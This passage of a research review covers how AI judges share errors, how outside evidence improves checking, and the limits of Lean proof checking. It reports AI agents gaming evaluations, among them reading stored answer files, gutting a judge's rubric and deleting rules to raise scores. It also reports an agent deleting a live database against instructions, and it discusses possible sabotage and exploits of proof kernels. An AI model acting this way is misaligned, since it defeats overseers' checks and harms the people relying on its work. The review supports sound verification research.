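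|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| The same task with other sentences (SNLI) | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Which of two explanations fits better? (AlphaNLI) | 0.33 | 0.48 |

The newer panel's errors overlap more on all three tasks, as we would expect from the 2025 studies if newer models are more accurate. The larger panel also has up to five models from one company, while the smaller one has at most two, but this difference probably explains little of the increase. In Kohli's data, pairs of models from the same company had a correlation only 0.047 higher than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each developer, the remaining seven were equivalent to just 1.93 independent votes.

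Another 2026 study, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch), found that different models' errors overlapped heavily, but that the overlap did not increase with capability. It tested three ordinary language models and two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. All five graded essays, chatbot replies and other work against written criteria. On each decision model's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict in 96% of cases for a model called Jev and 86.5% for Perplexity's Decider. Independent errors would have matched in about half of cases. When each language model was replaced with a more expensive one from the same company, the figures fell to 94.8% and 79.8%. Two of the three replacements were older than the cheaper models, so this is a weak test of whether overlap increases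 with capability.

### Tasks with definite answers

Both panel studies used language tasks on which people disagree. A judge marked wrong on such a task may just have given an answer that a minority of people would give, and several judges could give that same answer without having made a mistake.

Kohli's other results suggest this is not the main explanation. On the 179 sentence pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two replies and the right choice is fixed in advance, they were worth 1.99 votes.

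Other tasks with definite answers show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, which was lower than the best single model's 90.5%.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models forecast real events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes them equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people from other research, which would make three people equivalent to 1.9 to 2.5 independent forecasters. The comparison depends on how surprising each set of events was, because a surprising outcome pushes everyone's error in the same direction.

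### Choosing judges for their differences

Li and colleagues also found that the choice of judges matters more than their number. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges for a task and tried every panel that replaced one or two of them. They used their three language tasks and a set of online comments that judges had to label as toxic or not. They measured diversity as the number of people who, answering independently, would give equally varied answers.

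In all eight cases, some swap improved both diversity and accuracy. The most diverse panel that beat the original's accuracy was 25% to 56% more diverse and 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. For example, one panel of seven went from 85.9% to 87.0% accuracy, while its diversity rose from about 2.8 people to 4.2. The judges removed ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and those added ranked between 15th and last. The strongest judges had been duplicating one another, so a weaker judge with different errors was more useful.

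The researchers scored these panels on the same 1,000 items they had used to choose them. A gain of 0.1 points is one item, and they searched thousands of panels, so luck could explain the smallest accuracy gains. Choosing a panel this way also requires labeled items.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) avoided both problems by choosing panels without looking at the test questions. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using a file-compression program. Two texts compress better together when they share phrasing and structure, so pairs of models whose answers compressed poorly together counted as diverse. They then tested the most diverse five-model panels on ten benchmarks with fixed answers. These panels' majority votes were wrong on 11.4 of every 100 questions,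 compared with 12.7 for equally capable panels, and were right slightly more often.

This is better evidence that a team can find judges with more independent errors, but doing so removed only about one wrong answer in ten. Tieman and Markou think the gain is modest partly because the available judges differ little, even across 20 providers.

### Shared errors without labels

To measure how independent two checkers are, a team usually needs labels, which may not exist for the work it wants checked. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to measure part of the overlap between checkers without labels. They tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five sets of true and false claims.

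The method uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so if two models each accept both, they share an error. Nobody needs to know which claim is true to detect this. The proportion of pairs where this happens is a lower bound on the rate of shared errors.

Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of claims, one true and one false, and both accept the false claim in ten pairs. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim and so contradict themselves. The method therefore shows that the models share an error on at least 6% of the false claims, though the real figure is 10%. It misses the other four pairs because at least one model rejected the true claim and so did not contradict itself.

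Gorbett and colleagues prove that no method using only the verdicts can guarantee a higher bound. If two models both accept one claim and reject the other, their verdicts look the same whether the models are right or wrong.

The models tended to answer "yes" too readily, which makes contradictions more common. After the researchers corrected for this, the bound accounted for 30% to 78% of shared errors, depending on the claims. On the three harder datasets where they could form such pairs, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the bound guaranteed that at least 2% to 11% were false. The method works worst on models that rarely contradict themselves, because it can't detect shared errors that produce no contradictions.

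### Why another model family helped so little

Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether models from different families share fewer errors. For this comparison, they used *probes* instead of the models' written answers. A probe is a simple classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones using a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally.

With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With the other type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

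The shared-error formula explains this, because correlation controls only one of its two terms. The other is the overlap expected by chance, p1·p2, which depends on how often each checker is wrong. Two of the five families contained only one model each, and these were less accurate than average. Leaving them out makes the comparison fairer and gives these results for the first type of probe:

| Source of shared errors | Same family | Different families |
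|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Added by correlation | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Total | 9.8% | 8.9% |

Using a different model family reduced the rate of shared errors due to correlation by about one percentage point and left the rate expected by chance almost unchanged. Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both checkers would accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but lowering each checker's error rate to 15% while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%.

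Individual pairs of models shared errors on 0.5% to 29% of false claims, so the models' families are a poor guide to how often a particular pair will share errors.

### Reading activations instead of answers

Two models might give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons, so their activations could be more independent than their text. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by comparing the probes with the models' yes-or-no answers. They adjusted the comparison so that both methods accepted the same number of claims. Shared errors fell from 13.3% with the answers to 9.1% with the first type of probe.

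Almost all of the improvement came from higher accuracy. The chance term fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlation term fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The correlation itself was 0.25 for answers and 0.28 for probes. The probes had an advantage because the researchers had trained them on labelled claims, while the models answered without that training.

When two probes classified the same false claims, they disagreed on only about 40% of the claims the better probe got wrong. Confidence scores helped find some of the remaining errors. Of the claims both probes accepted, 10% were false, but this rose to about 23% in the tenth where the less confident probe's confidence was lowest. A human reviewer with limited time could start with those claims.

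These experiments used fixed claims. The overlap might be larger when one model checks text that another has written, as Gorbett and colleagues acknowledge.

### Shared training or shared difficulty

When judges' errors are correlated, a panel has a maximum number of effective votes, no matter how many judges are added. It is still uncertain why the correlation is so high and whether it would be as high for any group of capable judges.

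Developers train models on much of the same public text, and some also train them on other models' outputs. Tieman and Markou suspect that both practices make models more alike. A model with a new design can still share training with others. Perplexity's Decider answers in an unusual way, but it is a modified Qwen model, and an OpenAI model labelled some of its training examples.

Human results give some evidence that competent judges' errors need not overlap this much. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the tasks where nine models are worth 2.2 to 2.5. But the study treated the most common human answer as correct, so it could not count a mistake that most people made.

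Models could also err together because some questions are hard, as happened with separately written programs. Kohli controlled for difficulty by grouping sentence pairs by how much people disagreed about them. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the gap between the real panel and independent judges on the main task, or 13.5% with finer groups. Goel and colleagues also found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. But a question can be easy for people and hard for every current model, and a measure based on human disagreement would not capture that difficulty.

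AI judges may also make the same errors because they lack the same information. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, most of the AI judges gave lower grades than the human raters, who may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. To test this, the researchers suggest giving the same criteria to untrained people, or giving the AI judges graded examples. If untrained people made the same errors, or the examples removed them, the cause would be missing instructions rather than shared training.

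Mistakes in the answer key could also make errors look correlated, since accurate models would all appear wrong on the same items. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found highly correlated errors among 15 small models making numerical estimates, and notes that shared text, features of the questions or a faulty key could each produce them. But a faulty key is a poor explanation for Gorbett and colleagues' results, because their probes' errors were more correlated on the dataset with the cleanest labels (0.36) than on the one with the noisiest (0.19).

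The limit of about 2.6 votes is therefore best read as a measurement of particular models on particular tasks. The evidence does not show that all capable judges must share this limit, or that different training data would raise it much. All these studies compare existing models, which differ in data, methods and abilities at once.

In a controlled experiment, researchers would train two groups of models to the same accuracy. Models in the first group would learn from the same data and differ only in their random starting weights. Each model in the second group would learn from separate documents and separate human feedback, with no text generated by other models. Researchers would then compare error correlations within each group on new questions with complete instructions and carefully verified answers. A much lower correlation in the second group would suggest that shared training data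 leads models to make the same errors, while similar correlations would suggest that the cause is the questions themselves or something common in how these models learn.

Separate documents can repeat the same popular misconceptions, so the experiment would also need invented facts, with false versions planted in only some models' training data. Matching the groups for accuracy would be difficult, since Goel and colleagues call it an open problem to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable. Small models would make the experiment affordable, but researchers would have to repeat it with larger ones because overlap seems to grow with accuracy.

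## Experiments on giving the checker outside evidence

If AI judges make the same errors because they lack the same information, switching to another model will not help. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example. Someone wanted to know what homeowners typically pay to build another storey onto a house. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and answered that the passages did not contain enough information. A model judge given only this answer found nothing wrong in three separate attempts. When given the passages as well, the same judge pointed out that one included a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

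A more capable judge could not have settled this from the answer alone. If the passages had said nothing about cost, the assistant could have written the same answer and been right. A judge that sees the same text in both cases has no basis for giving different verdicts. Only more information removes this limit, and it could come from running code, taking a measurement, retrieving a document or consulting a reference answer that the producer never saw. The producer's mistake did not affect any of these sources, so they can contradict it even if the checker and the producer are the same model.

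### The same judge with and without the source

Many comparisons change both the checker and the evidence at once. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, cites a test in which GPT-4 repaired 33.3% of faulty programs with its own feedback and 52.6% with feedback from people. The people may have had better information or better judgement.

Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether a document supported each of 1,100 claims, once without seeing the document and once with it. The models scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the document and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. Guessing would score 50%. In each condition, the models' scores differed by only about 2 percentage points, even though Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Flash. The worst model with the document beat the best model without it by about 19 points.

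A large gain is unsurprising here because the question is about the document. On long documents, access to the source raised accuracy in a similar task only from 68.9% to 70.0%. Evidence also did not always help the judge find more errors. In a test on 632 sentences from news summaries, giving the judge the article reduced the share of correct sentences it wrongly flagged from 80% to 31%, but also reduced the share of wrong sentences it caught from 93% to 84%.

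These experiments show that evidence can matter more than the choice of model. They didn't measure how strongly the judge's errors correlated with the producer's, so they don't show how much of the improvement in accuracy came from making those errors more independent.

Other studies found smaller gains. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had GPT-4o choose the more accurate of two long factual answers. With a simple prompt, adding web search raised its accuracy from 63% to 81%. With a more detailed prompt, adding search raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that checks claims in research papers. On 28 papers with published code, running the code reduced the rate at which the system wrongly marked claims as supported from 8.0% to 6.5%.

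### Relevant evidence and extra text

A judge might do better with a source simply because a longer prompt makes it more careful. To test this, Kumar and colleagues replaced the true source with one that belonged to another question:

| What the judge saw | Errors found | False alarms per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 61% | 12.4 |
| Another question's source | 76% | 20.9 |
| The true source | 92% | 7.5 |

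When given the wrong source, the judge flagged more claims, and some of the extra flags happened to be real errors. Only the true source increased the number of errors found while reducing false alarms. In another test, giving the judge only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, preserved 98% of its ability to find errors.

A correct reference answer can also mislead a judge. When the researchers gave the judge a human-written summary along with the news article, it flagged 70% of correct sentences instead of 31%. A good summary leaves things out, and the judge apparently treated anything missing from it as an error. On questions with a single right answer, however, a judge with the reference scored 91.9%, compared with 85.2% for one with the source material.

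*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) reports a similar control on code repair, using 290 cases in which a small model had failed a programming task eight times. The model got four more attempts in each condition. It solved 26 cases when it saw its failed code and facts from running it, 11 when generic advice replaced those facts, and 8 when it saw only the failed code. But it also solved 26 when it discarded the failed code and started again, so the facts seem to have helped mainly by offsetting the harm of rereading a bad attempt. The models tested had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones may make better use of the same facts.

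### When the producer acts on the report

A checker's false alarms do more damage if the producer automatically revises its work in response. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 1,080 responses to instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as length or format. A judge reviewed each response, the model that wrote it revised it once, and the program scored the result. They repeated the experiment with factual questions and arithmetic problems.

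| Feedback to the producer | Requirements met | Factual answers correct | Arithmetic solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the evidence | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the evidence | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No report, only "revise" | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Exact report from the scoring method | 90% | 81% | 91% |

In the instruction test, the judge without the evidence saw neither the instruction nor its requirements. Its reports led the producer to meet 90 requirements it had missed and break 331 it had met. A producer that was only told to revise fixed 98 and broke 56, because it could still reread the instruction. Each further round of uninformed feedback made the responses worse.

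Hiding the whole instruction is an extreme condition, so the researchers also tried showing the judge the user's request without the detailed requirements. A deployed reviewer that cannot see a company's internal policy is in a similar position. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 percentage points.

The choice of judge still mattered once the evidence was available. When the judges could see the arithmetic problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash's feedback lowered accuracy by 2 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5's raised it by 5.7. Haiku's feedback improved the results in all three tests when it had the evidence and made them worse in all three when it didn't.

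### Votes without evidence

A producer can change its answer because of other models' opinions, even when they give it no new evidence. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu had models answer multiple-choice questions, showed them how many peers disagreed, and let them answer again. The peers gave no arguments or sources.

A revision does harm exactly when the original answer was right, so a filter that blocks harmful revisions has to determine whether that answer was right, which is the same problem as checking it. Hu measured how well signals such as the model's confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89, depending on the model and the questions.

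Hu then let groups of models revise repeatedly. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, groups that began mostly right reached the right consensus 71% to 100% of the time. Groups that began mostly wrong reached it at most 32% of the time, and enlarging the groups from 6 models to 24 did not help. Hu recommends adding an external verifier or retrieved evidence before models revise, but the main experiments varied only the peers. Models abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when their peers were unanimously wrong as when their peers were divided.

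### Learning from itself or from the world

The same problem arises when a system learns from its own output. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, compared three learning loops on 48 hidden rules, each of which generates a sequence of zeros and ones. No language model took part. A program saw the first eight digits and searched a pool of 11,250 possible rules for one that fitted. It then received one more digit in each of 14 rounds:

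| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on later digits | Hidden rules recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The program's current best guess | 53.8% | 1 of 48 |
| The true rule, at a random position | 99.0% | 42 of 48 |
| The true rule, where the program was least certain | 100% | 48 of 48 |

In all three loops, the program's chosen rule agreed with every digit it had accepted. This agreement was no sign of progress, because a digit generated by the current guess always matches that guess, but a true digit eliminates every rule that gets it wrong.

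The result follows partly from the design, because the verified loops received up to 14 true digits that the closed loop did not, the pool always contained the right rule, and the verifier never made a mistake. The experiment shows why outside evidence can correct a loop, but not how much a language model would gain from the imperfect evidence it usually gets.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found a related pattern in language models. They rewarded models for being confident in an answer or for giving the same answer repeatedly, and performance rose at first and later fell with every method of this kind. Such training strengthens whatever answer the model already favours, which helps only while that answer is usually right. Training on small datasets avoided this decline. Rewards from problems whose answers are easier to check than to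 find also avoided it in preliminary tests.

### Where a test gets its expected answer

Running a program shows what it does, but not what it should have done. A test therefore needs an expected answer from somewhere, and software engineers call the difficulty of supplying one the *oracle problem*. Some tools can find faults without an expected answer for each input:

- A crash detector runs a program on many inputs and reports those that make it crash. A related tool, a sanitiser, also reports illegal uses of memory. As Ghanem notes, crash testing doesn't find a program that quietly leaks data.
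- A static analyser reads code without running it and reports known patterns of error, such as using a variable before it has a value. It can't tell whether the code gives the right people access or follows a company's business rules.
- A test suite without expected answers can still detect crashes, timeouts and violations of general rules. For example, sorting a list should not remove any items.

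Each tool still relies on a rule that someone supplied, such as that programs should not crash. None of them would flag a function that prints "1h 0m 0s" instead of "1h", because catching that error requires a specification or an example of the correct output.

Tests that a model writes for its own code may also reject correct programs. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) reports that, on two sets of basic programming tasks, most of the programs that failed self-written tests were correct. By contrast, the errors that Luo and colleagues' agents reported were nearly always real. Task difficulty probably explains some of this difference. Most of those agents' first solutions were wrong, so a failed check usually pointed to a real fault. When most programs are correct, faulty tests will reject more correct ones.

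### Fixed checks and faulty evidence

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes using program-based checks to control AI agents that improve their own instructions. One model proposed a change and another graded it, but fixed rules could overrule the grader. Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds of changes, across ten sets of test cases that were mostly on contract review. Six followed a drop in test scores, and three stopped instructions that told an agent to read files or run commands. The work had no comparison group without the checks, so the count doesn't show how much harm they prevented.

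Wahi also reports failures in the evidence. In one case, a model replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, so the scoring program gave everything a default 3 out of 5. The system selected this broken version as an improvement because the default scores happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's earlier ratings were. Wahi includes this case among the 13 but writes that only a human audit caught it.

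In another case, data-processing software turned a human reviewer's finding of a violation into a label meaning "compliant". This made an agent that correctly reported missing tax clauses appear wrong, and the system deleted its tax rules to improve the score. Some agents also found stored answer files and scored 100% on a 47-case test. Without the files, the score was 68.1%. One test case had an absurd expected answer that no honest agent would give, so passing it exposed the cheating.

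A checker can also misuse good evidence. In Findeis and colleagues' system, a model interprets the search results, and nothing else verifies the websites. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a check that runs on the wrong version of a program, which could lead a model to repair code the check never tested.

The text a checker retrieves may itself have been written by a language model. Kumar and colleagues cite an estimate that language models had altered 17.5% of sentences in computer-science abstracts within a year of ChatGPT's release. If a web page repeats a model's mistake, finding that page adds no independent support for the claim. To get that support, a checker would have to trace the claim to an original record or measurement.

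### When the evidence arrives

Outside evidence can replace a reviewer's judgement only if it arrives before someone has to act. For some high-stakes questions it does, but for others it comes years later or not at all:

| Question | Outside evidence | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Does a software patch stop a known attack? | Running the attack on the patched program | Before release |
| Does a legal filing quote a ruling correctly? | The text of the ruling | Before filing |
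| Does a radiotherapy machine deliver the planned dose? | A measurement on a dummy | Before treatment |
| Does a new drug cause a rare side effect? | Records from many patients | Often after approval |
| Will a borrower repay? | Payment records | Years later, and only if the lender approves the loan |
| Would a prisoner who was refused parole have reoffended? | None | Never |
| Would an AI system sabotage its work if it expected no one to notice? | Tests that imitate the situation | Before use, but the system may recognise the test |

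Evidence that arrives after an action is still useful if people can undo the action. Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a live database despite an instruction to make no changes. A backup made recovery possible. Ghanem therefore proposes letting AI systems act without approval for each action only within limits that an accountable person has set, and only where the organisation can reverse the action in an acceptable time. A wrong drug dose or a wrongful imprisonment does not meet the second condition.

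## Computer-checked proofs in mathematics

Mathematics is the best real test so far of replacing a human check. Referees traditionally read a proof and judge whether each step follows from the ones before. A proof assistant is a program that makes the same check on proofs written in a formal language with exact rules. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, and in 2026 AI systems began producing Lean proofs faster than anyone could read them.

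*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes how quickly computer-checked proof has changed. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. That proof has 13 million lines, far more than a referee could check by hand.

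### What Lean's kernel does

A person or model usually writes a Lean proof as a series of short commands, such as one to simplify an expression. Lean's outer software expands these commands into a complete proof that spells out every step. A separate program, the *kernel*, then checks each step against a fixed set of rules. For example, if a proof applies the theorem "n + 0 = n for every whole number n" to the number 7, the kernel confirms that 7 is a whole number, derives "7 + 0 = 7", and checks that the next step can use this result. The kernel accepts the proof only if the final result matches the statement of the theorem being proved.

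The kernel's result depends only on the statement and the proof, so the producer's identity, training and past mistakes make no difference. Unlike the check in an interactive proof, this one involves no chance, because the kernel goes through the whole argument.

Anyone who accepts the verdict still has to trust four things:

- the kernel, including the compiler and computer that run it
- the axioms, which the proof may assume without justification
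- the definitions of the terms in the theorem
- the theorem statement itself

Lean's three standard axioms include the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians already accept. Hales also cites a 1997 result by B. Werner that a close relative of Lean's logic can be translated into ordinary set theory, with some added assumptions about very large infinite sets. However, a Lean file can add its own axioms, and a false one would make any statement provable. The word "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, also counts as an axiom. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* explains that listing the axioms behind a theorem therefore exposes an unfinished proof.

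### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company withdrew three of them less than a day later. The Xena Project's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) attributed the withdrawal to a sign error. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did.

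A kernel would normally catch a sign error, because the next step would no longer follow. But we can infer little from the three withdrawals about how many errors remain. Readers had found this error in under 1% of the roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code, after less than a day. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that OpenAI had warned in its notes on the release that some results without formal proofs might contain errors.

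### Four tests for a Lean proof

The Xena Project recommends asking four questions before believing that Lean has confirmed a theorem, especially if AI wrote the code:

1. Does the statement in Lean match the statement in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

In November 2026, the Xena Project wrote that nobody had yet applied these tests systematically to OpenAI's release. It had no reason to expect failures, but found that the Lean code accompanying a paper may cover less than the paper does. For about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the main theorem, and OpenAI had not said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries.

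The second test can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the Xena Project's blogger to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the blogger's computer ran out of memory. The code compiled only after Anthropic lent the blogger a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The tool Comparator can carry out most of the third test. Someone writes the theorem's statement in a separate file and lists the permitted axioms, and Comparator checks that the submitted code proves that statement using only those axioms. Reservoir, Lean's package directory, has instructions for running a second kernel as well, which helps with the fourth test. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends Comparator for any proof that might be "malicious", which includes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs. This precaution is sensible even without any intent to deceive,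 because a system rewarded for getting proofs accepted may find a loophole instead of a proof.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how an AI-written website applied the four tests to its own 26 Lean files. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, but after repairs, six kernels accepted all 26. However, 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. AI agents compared the pages with the files, and nobody measured how many mismatches they missed.

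### A false proof that passed two kernels

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" in Lean. Lean's official kernel accepted it, as did a version of nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey had written separately in another programming language.

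Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, which showed that the official kernel was at fault. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, reports that Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after Gopinathan's report. The bug was a programming mistake, and Lean's underlying logic was sound. The official kernel had skipped a check on part of certain complicated definitions. Nanoda made that check but skipped an unrelated one, and the false proof exploited both gaps.

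Lean's outer software would have rejected the faulty definition, but the proof sent the definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested blocking that route. De Moura rejected the idea because an attacker could get around the outer software in other ways, so the kernel has to catch bad proofs by itself.

The two kernels failed on the same input even though they had different authors, languages and bugs. Programs with unrelated faults sometimes did the same in the N-version experiments. A second kernel protects well against accidental mistakes, but less well against a producer that can keep changing a proof until both kernels accept it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen a report of nanoda's bug.

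A fix for nanoda had come out about a week before Gopinathan's report, so the current version would have rejected the proof. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its developer had copied that part of the official design.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took the failure as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers. Paulson, who works on the proof assistant Isabelle, knew of no case of a separate checker catching an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. The alternative is a smaller kernel with only a few basic rules. Features such as recursive definitions would be built from those rules outside the kernel, where a mistake could not make the kernel accept a contradiction.

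De Moura published contrary evidence two days later. Lean's developers, with help from an OpenAI researcher and an AI system specialised in security, had found more mistakes in the official kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. These were bugs the developers had gone looking for, not false proofs already in circulation, but they show that a second kernel can catch errors the first misses.

Lean now includes four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent, under heavy supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. This means con-leche's checking method never accepts a proof of a contradiction, provided that the set theory used in the argument is itself consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes some such assumption unavoidable.

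The official kernel checked Claude's consistency proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have accepted a faulty proof. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also contain a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation follows the same method. A compiler bug would now have to affect both versions to go unnoticed.

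Software around the kernel can mislead people too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) showed a bug outside the kernel that made a nonsensical proof appear with Lean's usual marks of approval. Size is also a problem, because one Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines and, according to de Moura, the current way of rechecking proofs with external kernels does not scale to projects this large.

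### A correct proof of the wrong statement

However many kernels check a proof, they can't protect against a theorem that means something different from what people think it means. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built an example from the Goldbach conjecture. In the usual version for odd primes, every even number n from 6 upwards is the sum of two such primes, p and q. This statement doesn't need subtraction, but replacing "p + q = n" with "(p + q) − n = 0" looks harmless.

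In Lean, however, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. The new statement therefore requires only that p + q be no larger than n, and the primes 3 and 3 always satisfy it. For n = 20, their sum is 6, and 6 − 20 = 0 in Lean. This change made a famous open problem trivial. All six kernels that Karazoupis used correctly accepted the proof, because it is valid for the new statement. When Karazoupis checked 999,998 even numbers with ordinary arithmetic, 3 + 3 gave the right total only for n = 6.

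Some mistakes in a statement become apparent because they make it impossible to prove. The Xena Project gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that accidentally allows zero, which is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. A model searching for any proof that Lean will accept is more likely to succeed if the statement contains such a mistake, so looking only at successful proofs tends to select for it.

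Reading the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof, but it can still take a lot of work. One Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond mathlib, Lean's carefully reviewed library of mathematics. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The Xena Project's blogger has not met anyone who claims to have checked the most exceptional groups on the list.

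The blogger considers Axiom's proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense if someone had accidentally left a real group off the list, because the theorem would then be false. But the proof would not rule out a definition broad enough to include groups that don't belong on the list, since that could make the theorem easier to prove.

Examples can help catch such mistakes. In the Goldbach case, trying n = 20 is enough. Two groups could also write the statement separately and prove in Lean that the versions are equivalent, although both groups might misread the original in the same way.

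### The Navier–Stokes proof in prose and in Lean

A correct statement with a correct Lean proof can still leave doubts about the accompanying paper. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether smooth flows can break down. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that they can if a suitable smooth force acts on the fluid, and published both a paper and a Lean proof. This result establishes two of the alternatives in the official problem, though *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) notes that OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

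In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the Lean code with the original paper. The code proves the theorem, which they do not dispute. They object that the code does not follow the original paper's argument, so it cannot confirm that argument. They do not claim that the argument is wrong.

Their first example is a bound on the size of a function and its derivatives. To control m derivatives of the output, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input and the Lean code uses m + 5, so the Lean result is weaker. Both proofs add up infinitely many terms, but the Lean version uses the extra derivative to make the terms shrink faster. In the second example, which concerns the fluid's pressure, Lean proves a different bound by a substantially different method.

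The final theorem evidently doesn't depend on the paper's versions, since the Lean proof works without them. But a mathematician who used the m + 4 bound in another problem would be relying on an argument that this Lean code has not checked.

Mismatches like these arise from how AI systems write formal proofs. The system starts from the paper's argument and revises its code until Lean accepts it. If a step in the paper is wrong, the system can repair it or find another route without having to report the change. Bastounis and colleagues show this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the expression equals 1, but this factorisation gives −1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced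 a valid proof of the claim.

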